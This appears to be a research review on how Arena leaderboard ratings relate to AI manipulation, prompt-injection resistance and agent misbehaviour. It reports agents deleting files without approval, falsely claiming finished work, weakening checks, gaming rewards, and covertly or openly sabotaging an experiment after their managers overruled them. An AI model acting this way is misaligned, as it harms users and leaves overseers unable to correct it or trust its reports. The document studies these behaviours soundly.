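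The same arithmetic applies to a leaderboard. Suppose two otherwise equal models each win half their battles against the other. If one manipulates 2% of voters into always choosing it, its win rate rises to 51%, a lead of about 7 points on Arena's scale. The other 98% of voters would never see the manipulation.

Arena makes targeting harder because its voters are anonymous. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators, whom a model usually has no information about. But a request for personal advice can reveal a lot about its writer.

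The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some cases. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

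No real users took part, so the study can't measure how many people would reward a model for manipulating them. It shows what training can do if a few would. Wen and colleagues found that training models on approval made real people accept more wrong answers, which makes the mechanism more credible, but their experiments did not involve harmful personal advice.

### Competition for sales, votes and attention

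El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write what the majority preferred. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts for misrepresentation of products or for disinformation.

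| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen on social media and amounts to about three more deceptive posts in every hundred. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another, whereas each row of the table describes a single trained model.

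Deception can't explain most of Llama's improvement in sales. Training added only about 0.3 misleading pitches per hundred, so even if each one turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for about 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. The audience must have liked something else about the new pitches, and the extra deception was largely a by-product.

El and Zou tested this result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulation had predicted almost exactly this rate, so the simulated audience seems to have been a good guide to people's preferences about sales pitches. A win rate of 56.2% is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, so for sales, a large gain in preference came with a very small rise in deception. The researchers did not repeat the test for elections or social media, where deception rose more.

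### Political persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

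One method used a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. On open models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. By comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

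The likely explanation is that persuasive models make more claims. Of eight strategies, the most effective was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. When the March version of GPT-4o did this, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims themselves did not seem to add persuasiveness, since Llama 3.1 405B became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. Training open models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

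These results don't measure a disposition to manipulate, because the models were following instructions and changing someone's mind with good evidence isn't manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't ask people which answers they preferred. But Arena itself gives an example of a long, fact-filled answer that wins votes despite its errors, which suggests that voters may reward a similar style.

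### Scores for manipulating and being manipulated

*Pressure Reveals Character*, the study of 24 models under pressure, has separate categories for Non-Manipulation and Robustness. The accompanying *Alignment Leaderboard* describes Non-Manipulation as avoiding deceptive framing, emotional manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable users. It describes Robustness as resisting attacks on the model. But the paper's Non-Manipulation category also tests whether models resist users who gradually escalate their requests. A low Non-Manipulation score can therefore mean that a model manipulates people, that people can manipulate it, or both.

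Non-Manipulation was the models' weakest category, with an average score of 3.52 out of 5. Scores ranged from about 2.4 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.87 for the best model. Closed models averaged 4.32 and open models 2.93. One of the hardest tests was clearly about how models treat users. It checked whether they put commercial interests ahead of the user's, and the average score was 2.74.

Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the three with the best overall scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which ranked first overall, scored 4.03 on Robustness and 4.88 on Safety. OpenAI's models had the highest average Robustness score, at 4.43, followed by Anthropic's at 3.92, while Google's averaged 3.29. Anthropic's models averaged 4.73 on Non-Manipulation, so a developer can do very well in that category and less well in Robustness.

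### Resistance to planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent data on prompt injection, which come from a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful while working for a user. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

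Participants chose which models to attack, so those rates are not strictly comparable. The researchers therefore also ran a set of up to 2,679 successful attacks against every model, including two that had not been in the competition. These are some of the results:

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 30% |
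| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | open | 53% |

Open models were generally more vulnerable, but some closed models from Google and Amazon were about as easy to attack. These rates are far higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. The rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

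In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final reply concealed it. A voter reading that reply would have had no reason to rate the model lower.

A few of these models appeared in earlier comparisons with Arena. Gemini 3 Pro ranked above Claude Opus 4.5, yet the attacks worked more than six times as often on Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above GPT-5 and Grok 4 but was much easier to attack than either. Ratings would have been a poor guide to resistance in these cases, though the versions may not match exactly and there are too few models to establish a correlation.

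Capability was also a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Scores on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, had a correlation of −0.31 with the attack success rate. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models this correlation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

A model can also appear resistant because it follows instructions poorly. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), the models that were hardly affected by planted instructions also tended to fail to follow the detailed instructions for their legitimate task. A model that gets better at following instructions could therefore win more votes but become easier to attack, unless its developer trains it to ignore planted instructions.

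### Arena ratings and manipulation

There seems to be no published correlation between leaderboard ratings and either manipulating users or resisting manipulation. The closest is in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which compares the Arena ratings of 12 models with their scores for manipulating users. Each model had four-turn conversations with a user played by GPT-4o in 1,000 scenarios. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, giving up to ten points for each of 15 manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail.

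Five of the 12 models had ratings above 1,420. Four of these were also the four most manipulative: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was not among the most manipulative, although it had the second-highest rating.

Yue and colleagues don't calculate the Spearman correlation between rating and manipulation, but these facts imply that it is between +0.13 and +0.96, whatever the order of the remaining models. Higher-rated models therefore tended to manipulate more in this sample, though with only 12 models that could be due to chance.

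Capability could explain the pattern, since most of the lower-rated models were older or smaller, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test also measures obedience, because the researchers gave each model a hidden goal, told it the user's weaknesses and forbade it to mention the goal. Hiding the goal counted as manipulation, so a model that followed its instructions well would get a worse score. When the researchers instead told DeepSeek V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for making users dependent each fell by more than a point. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that rates varied widely with the prompt and scenario, and that the most extreme rates required explicit permission that deployed products don't normally give.

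The results of *Pressure Reveals Character* suggest the opposite, that higher-rated models exploit users less. Its scores for sycophancy and for not exploiting users' emotions both have a correlation of 0.89 with the study's general alignment factor, so the rough estimate for sycophancy, a correlation of +0.47 with Arena ratings, applies here too. Both studies could be right, because they used different models and only one gave every model a hidden goal to pursue.

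The same calculation is much less informative about whether ratings predict resistance to manipulation. One of the Robustness tests measures whether models correctly prioritize instructions from different sources, and its correlation with the general factor is only 0.43. Its expected correlation with Arena ratings is therefore about 0.43 × 0.53 ≈ +0.23, but anything from −0.54 to +0.99 is consistent with the known figures.

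## Goal-directed misbehaviour in agents

An attacker can turn an agent against its user by planting instructions, but agents also break their users' rules when nobody is attacking them, often while trying to finish a task.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an email agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent began deleting emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost from the model's working memory.

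*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates ordinary errors from cases in which a model conceals information or breaks an instruction because this advances an objective. An agent that loses track of an instruction can look the same in a log as one that breaks it to get something done, so counts of agent misbehaviour probably include some of both.

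### What a chat voter can't see

A voter in an ordinary Arena battle usually reads one answer from each model. An agent may read files, run commands and edit code many times before it replies to the user. Even a user who gives an agent real work will often read only its final report.

An agent's report of what it did can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands on a computer. In several cases, the agents reported completing a task, but the state of the system contradicted their reports. In a study by the research organisation Transluce, a coding agent had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one that it couldn't convert, then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests.

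A user who doesn't check the files will probably prefer a report that leaves out a missing test to an honest one that mentions it. Leaderboard votes can therefore reward this misbehaviour as well as fail to detect it.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) points out that current agent benchmarks mainly check whether an agent completed a task, not how. It uses the term "corrupt success" for a completed task that conceals a violation along the way, and proposes scoring an agent's procedure separately from its result.

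### How Agent Arena scores agents

Arena runs a separate leaderboard for agents, called Agent Arena, which doesn't use pairwise votes. People bring their own tasks to the site's Agent Mode, and the platform picks the model for each session at random. At launch, Arena scored five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's final click on a task is approval or disapproval.
- **Praise or complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more of one or the other.
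- **Steerability:** whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix something after a correction.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, the score is the difference between a model's average outcome and the average across all models:

effect of model *m* = E[Y | *m*] − (1/M) Σ E[Y | *k*]

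Here Y is the outcome of a session, M is the number of models, and the sum runs over every model *k*. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average for all models is 60%, the model's effect is +10 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, then averages each model's effects across the signals to get a "net improvement" score.

Random assignment is a strength because it evens out differences in the tasks each model gets. If users chose their own models, a model popular with professional programmers might get harder tasks and look worse. The sample is also large. In one week Arena recorded 128,244 sessions, with an average of about 16.5 tool calls each.

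But none of the five signals directly detects goal-directed misbehaviour. The first three depend on the user's reaction, so if an agent leaves part of a job undone and the user believes its claim to have finished, the session counts as a success. Arena has seen this happen and calls it "bluffing". The other two signals mostly measure technical competence, so neither penalises an agent for deleting the wrong folder with a command that runs successfully.

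Arena updated this leaderboard on 18 November 2026 under the name Agent Arena Index and changed some of its signals, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### The Arena Alignment Index

The Arena Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, looks for misbehaviour directly. It covers 27 models and more than 90,000 real agent sessions, and combines three kinds of failure into one score, where higher is better. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them as follows:

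- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something the user did not ask for.
- **False attribution:** it credits a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion:** it falsely claims to have finished a task.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 87.9, Claude Opus 5.5 83.2 and Grok 4.7 82.7, each the highest score from its company. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth overall and a Claude Fable model ninth.

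The lowest rates that any model achieved for the three kinds of failure were 0.89%, 1.98% and 2.34%. If these are shares of sessions, even a model that matched the best rate on all three would fail in between 2.3% and 5.2% of sessions, depending on how often the failures occurred together. Arena cites deleting files without permission as one way leading models still fail.

False attribution fits goal-directed misbehaviour least well. An agent that credits a quotation to the wrong author may simply be inaccurate. A model could therefore improve its index score by making fewer such errors without becoming more obedient.

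The differences between neighbouring models are also uncertain. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model, so a measured failure rate of 2.34% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes roughly 2,300 sessions per model, but distinguishing 1.98% from 2.5% takes about 12,700.

Failures become more common as sessions get longer, which is what we should expect if each action carries some risk. If every tool call has the same small probability *p* of a failure, a session with *n* calls contains at least one failure with probability

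1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A *p* of 0.12% gives a failure in 2% of sessions with 16.5 calls and in 18% of sessions with 165 calls. This is only a rough guide, because real actions aren't independent and long jobs are also harder. Yue's inbox suggests that long sessions also fail more often because early instructions can get lost as the session's record grows.

Session length also complicates comparisons between models. Random assignment gives models similar tasks, but Arena notes that some models take more steps per turn and some lead users to continue for more turns. A model that users find very helpful could therefore have longer sessions and more chances to fail. Comparing only sessions of equal length would remove this effect, but it would also hide failures that occur because a model takes many unnecessary and risky steps.

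### Index scores and ratings

Some models rank in a different order on the index than on Arena's other leaderboards. GPT-6.1 Sol did better on the index than the Claude Fable model that came ninth. But GPT-6.1 Sol was 27th on the text leaderboard on 22 October, while Claude Fable 5.1, probably the version in the index, was ninth there a month later. On an Agent Arena chart from the autumn of 2026, Arena gave Claude Opus 5.5 a net improvement of +20.35% and GPT-6.1 Sol +13.72%, although GPT-6.1 Sol did better on the index.

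These two reversals show that neither leaderboard reproduces the alignment ranking, but two are far too few to calculate a meaningful Spearman correlation. The best published correlation between Arena ratings and a form of goal-directed misbehaviour is still from *PropensityBench*, and it is near zero (0.10).

Alignment and chat ratings would probably correlate positively across the 27 models, if only because of release dates. Arena reports that alignment improves across generations, and newer models also tend to have higher chat ratings.

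OpenAI's models show the same trend. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer in high-risk situations than GPT-5.6 Sol and takes fewer destructive actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had been much worse in this respect than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Yet it was a very useful agent by the standards of the time, with an Agent Arena score of +10.86% on 13 August, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's +9.78% (Arena, 2026). Users' reactions barely reflected the difference in safety.

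*Pressure Reveals Character* offers a less direct estimate. The calculation used for sycophancy gives an expected correlation with Arena ratings of about 0.96 × 0.53 ≈ +0.51 for avoiding strategic deception and −0.11 × 0.53 ≈ −0.06 for avoiding self-preservation. An agent from a highly rated, generally honest model family could therefore still resist being shut down.

### Arena's customers

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that every major lab used the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena's annualised revenue had been $30 million in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena announced the index together with a $200 million funding round that valued the company at $3.1 billion.

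This does not show that the index favours anyone. Arena's business also depends on a reputation for neutrality, and its funding announcement, as IT之家 quotes it, presents the company as a neutral third party. A subtler problem is that the paid service gives AI developers detailed analyses based on Arena users' feedback, which the developers could use to reduce the failures Arena can detect. Some of that work would make agents safer for everyone, but some might improve behaviour only in the kinds of session Arena records.

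An independent count of similar failures in other people's sessions would be a useful check.

### How often it happens in real coding work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. An LLM judge checked the sessions for overselling success, such as declaring an incomplete task done, and for monitor evasion, which means weakening the checks on the agent's work without permission.

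The judge also marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as destructive actions that are hard to reverse.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The SWE-chat rates are of the same order of magnitude as those of the best-behaved models in Arena's index, but Zhang counts only severe cases, and the definitions differ too much for a close comparison.

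The gap between the two columns is much more striking. It could come from the models, the tasks, the way people wrote their instructions or the software around the agent. Zhang warns against comparing models in these data because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that developers mainly used for small edits would have had fewer chances to misbehave than one that ran whole projects. Agent Arena's random assignment avoids this particular problem.

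A rate near 2% is low for any one session but still matters across many. A company that runs 1,000 sessions like those in SWE-chat every day would have about 19 severe cases of monitor evasion a day. A single user might need dozens of sessions to encounter one, and might not notice it.

### Staged tests of rule-breaking

Ordinary sessions seldom give an agent a strong reason to break a rule, so a low rate of rule-breaking in them is weak evidence about how the agent would behave in rare, high-stakes situations. The commentary on GPT-6 Astra criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason, saying they draw broad conclusions about alignment from tests of mundane tasks. Researchers therefore also stage situations in which the agent's goal conflicts with the rules.

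*ODCV-Bench* has 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target more easily by ignoring an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has a mandated version, which explicitly instructs the agent to optimise the target, and an incentivised version, which only puts it under pressure to do well. An agent that breaks a constraint in the mandated version may just be following orders too literally. The benchmark grades severity from 0 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counts towards the misalignment rate.

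*New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations*, by tiny-automates, reports violation rates from 1.3% to 71.4% across 12 models, with nine models between 30% and 50%. With 80 tests per model, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the benchmark can barely separate those nine. The lowest rate, about one violation in 80 tests, is clearly different from the highest.

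Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate, 71.4%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro still ranked 24th in chat users' votes on Arena's text leaderboard a year after its release. One model can't establish a trade-off, but someone who used chat ratings to choose an agent that respects constraints could have picked the worst of the 12.

Agents usually misbehave far more often in staged tests than in real sessions. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2% of test runs, about ten times the rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat. Staged tests make conflict unavoidable, so their rates can't predict how often an agent will misbehave at work, though they are better for showing what it does when a conflict arises.

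### Open and covert interference

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for situations in which an agent acts against its instructions for reasons of its own. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. In one fictional scenario, the agent runs experiments for a safety project at an AI company. The project is about to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent's managers have heard its objection and decided to go ahead.

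The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and an LLM judge classified what each model did. In an open intervention, the agent blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. In a covert one, it secretly altered the experiment and presented the result as genuine.

| Model | Covert | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
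| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

The models intervened in 100 of the 240 runs, 88 times openly and 12 times covertly. Both kinds of intervention override the people in charge, but open intervention does much less damage because the team can reverse it. After a covert intervention, the company could release a model wrongly believing that the experiment had worked. In the main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's summary described the run as a routine success, and the model disclosed the change only when the project lead asked specific questions. A user who relied on the summary would have had no reason to give the model a lower rating.

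Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. They developed the scenario by testing it repeatedly on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different version might have provoked other models. With only 20 runs, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert rate runs from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert interventions could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

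Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It intervened covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, although the numbers are too small to rule it out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of tests as a limit on fixed evaluations. The company combines these evaluations with monitoring in training and deployment and with adversarial audits, in which testers search for failures.

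Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 were all among the higher-rated models in the earlier study of manipulation. One of them hid its actions in more than half of its runs and another never did, so a high Arena rating didn't distinguish the two.

In another scenario, the user is the one doing wrong. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was misleading investors about how much money the company had left. In one run it sent misleading notices and removed evidence of a suspicious payment, but later refused to alter the minutes of a board meeting. In other runs it recognised the fraud. Once it refused to send the notice, and once it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting.

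The founder would probably have rated the agent most helpful in the run where it did the most harm to others. The run in which it warned the investors is harder to judge, because the warning protected the victims, but an agent that leaks its user's files whenever it suspects wrongdoing would also be dangerous when it is wrong.

### Rewards for finished tasks

If chat preferences are not the main source of this behaviour, training on tasks is the most likely alternative. Developers give a model a job such as fixing a program, check the result automatically and reward success. CSIS notes that in experiments, models sometimes learn to maximise such rewards in ways that lead them to disobey instructions.

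A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent can't finish a task within the rules. If it admits this, its reward is 0. If it breaks a rule to finish, it gets 1 unless the checker notices, which happens with probability *q* and costs it a penalty *c*. The expected reward for breaking the rule is

(1 − *q*) − *qc*

which is above 0 whenever *q* is less than 1/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, breaking the rule pays unless the checker always notices. With a penalty of 4, it pays only if the checker notices less than 20% of the time. A checker that looks only at the finished program will miss most violations that happened on the way.

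Agents break rules even in settings where no person is voting on their output. UK AISI found models exceeding the explicit limits set in hacking exercises, although nobody had prompted them to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated search to review transcripts from its own agent benchmarks and found agents that had obtained the solutions or exploited the way the test awarded points. People confirmed each case of successful cheating, though the search may have missed others.

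These findings fit the task-reward explanation but don't prove it. The models had been through many kinds of training, and an agent could learn from user approval that apparent success matters, then apply this to an automated test. Newer agents also break rules less, which wouldn't happen if more training on tasks always produced more rule-breaking, unless developers are getting better at catching and penalising it.

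Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence that user approval can have a similar effect. Their model, trained on simulated users' ratings, learned to claim bookings it hadn't made. Arena would call this deceptive completion, and the model learned it without being rewarded for actually completing any task. By contrast, the coding model trained by Wen and colleagues became more misleading when its reward came from simple program tests. Both experiments rewarded the model for appearing to succeed.

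The likely cause therefore differs between behaviours. Either kind of reward can teach an agent to claim that it has finished when it hasn't. Task training is a more plausible source of unauthorised deletion than chat votes, because a chat model has no files to delete. Neither explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert sabotage well, because running the experiment as its managers asked would have both finished the task and pleased them.

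## Experiments that train one model on preferences

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training by changing how one model is trained, then measuring how much people like its answers and how it behaves.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked a model for help with a text task and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking the model to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two.

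A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness preferences did much worse than chance (50%) on the other set, so one trained for helpfulness usually preferred the more harmful answer. The prompts partly explain this, since the most helpful answer to someone who asks how to rob a bank is also the most harmful one. Reward models trained on both sets learned both kinds of preference, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportion of each set in the training data.

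The assistants trained with these reward models showed a similar pattern. Those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, while those trained on both sets were much less harmful and also very helpful. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started from helpful-only models and trained them to be harmless. Arena doesn't ask voters to consider harm, so its votes probably resemble the helpfulness set more than the two sets combined.

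*Safe RLHF* also separated the two judgements. Crowd workers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model *R* for helpfulness and a cost model *C*, which is above 0 for harmful answers and below 0 for harmless ones. The language model then had to solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

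Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and *d* sets how strict the limit is. The researchers turned the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ)]

θ stands for the model's parameters, J_R for the average reward, and J_C for the average cost plus *d*. Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ. While the answers are too harmful, J_C is positive and λ grows, which makes harm more expensive. Once the model is within the limit, λ shrinks and training concentrates on helpfulness.

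After three rounds of this training, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 2.45% of the test prompts, down from 53.08%. In human comparisons, its helpfulness rating rose by 364 points and its harmlessness rating by 238, on a scale similar to Arena's. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties, and none balanced the two goals as well.

In another experiment, closer to leaderboard voting, the researchers asked crowd workers only which answer was better overall and trained a model on those choices in the conventional way. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate judgements. Overall preference was therefore a weak safety signal here, though training on it did not make the model more harmful.

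*Safe RLHF* limits the average harmfulness score of a model's answers, so a model can meet the limit and still give some very harmful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model will meet even this average limit.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small open models on five measures before and after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then learned from comparisons between answers, either through reinforcement learning against a reward model or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a reward model.

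| Measure | Change after all training | Step mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | negligible | imitation raised it slightly, comparisons lowered it |
| Agreement with stereotypes | up 150% | imitation |
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | from 56.8% to about 39% | both |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | down 25% | imitation |
| Leaking private information | up 12% | comparisons |

The increases in measured bias and ethics may both come from the model learning to say "yes" more often. The stereotype test measures how often a model says "yes" when asked if it agrees with a biased statement. In the ethics test, the model is asked whether various acts are against human morality. All of the acts are immoral, so "no" is always counted as an error. Saying "yes" more often would therefore make a model look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise in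 bias comes from sycophancy.

The fall in truthfulness may not occur in larger models. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and expected similar trends in bigger ones. But Bai and colleagues, whose largest model had 52 billion parameters, found that their training improved large models' TruthfulQA scores, and the improvement grew with size.

### Does safety training survive training for helpfulness?

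Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests before they train it on preferences. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured how much of this refusal behaviour remains after preference training. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse, then trained them with DPO on 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI judgements. The versions differed only in the text used at the end of their pretraining.

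After DPO, the version that had finished its earlier training on ordinary web text refused harmful requests 32 percentage points less often, averaged over three tests. The version that had finished on text about harmful scenarios and safety refused them 24 points less often, although it had refused no more often than the first version before DPO. Its refusals were less accurately targeted than this figure suggests, because it also refused more harmless requests. The difference between the two versions remained when the researchers trained on Chatbot Arena votes instead of UltraFeedback.

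The team then trained both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Refusal fell by 17 points in the web-text version and by 6 in the other. This training didn't use anyone's preferences, so a model can lose refusals simply because further training doesn't reward them.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, got a more encouraging result for agents. The tasks were mostly legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters went through DPO for safety and then for helpfulness, using scores from LLM judges. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain persisted:

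persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_both is the safety score after both rounds of training, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_safe the score after safety training alone. For example, scores of 1.84, 1.0 and 2.0 respectively would give a persistence of 84%, the figure the study found.

But safety and helpfulness still traded off, with a strong negative correlation of about −0.88 across all the training combinations (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once only moved the models to another point on the same trend line. In the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and some agents did well on both, for example by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. The models did not learn these strategies, so the trade-off came from how they learned, and the tasks did not make it inevitable.

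The two studies' results are compatible because one measured refusals of harmful requests and the other measured careful behaviour on legitimate tasks. People didn't rate the trained models in either study, so the results can't show whether a model that became less safe would also have climbed a leaderboard.

### Ten agents train the same model

*RSI Arena*, an experiment run in September and October 2026, did measure both. Ten AI agents, each powered by a different frontier model, independently trained the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B. No human chose the training data or wrote the training code. The agents' instructions said that people would evaluate the results but never mentioned safety.

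In Stage 1, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls. All ten began with supervised fine-tuning on public data, and six went on to preference training. Visitors to an AI conference and a website then compared the resulting models without knowing which was which. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model with style control to calculate ratings from 795 votes. They also ran four safety-related tests: StrongREJECT and FORTRESS for harmful answers, MASK for lying under pressure, and BBQ for social bias.

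BBQ is a set of questions that invite stereotypes. For example, a question might introduce an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. If the text gives no evidence, the right answer is that it's impossible to tell. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

In Stage 2, each agent received the battles its own model had played (213 to 276 per model), including both answers and the vote, and had three more days to improve the model. People then compared the new models in a second arena, which produced 1,096 votes for the ratings. NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant version of the base model, was included in both arenas so the researchers could measure each model's progress by the gap between its rating and NVIDIA Instruct's.

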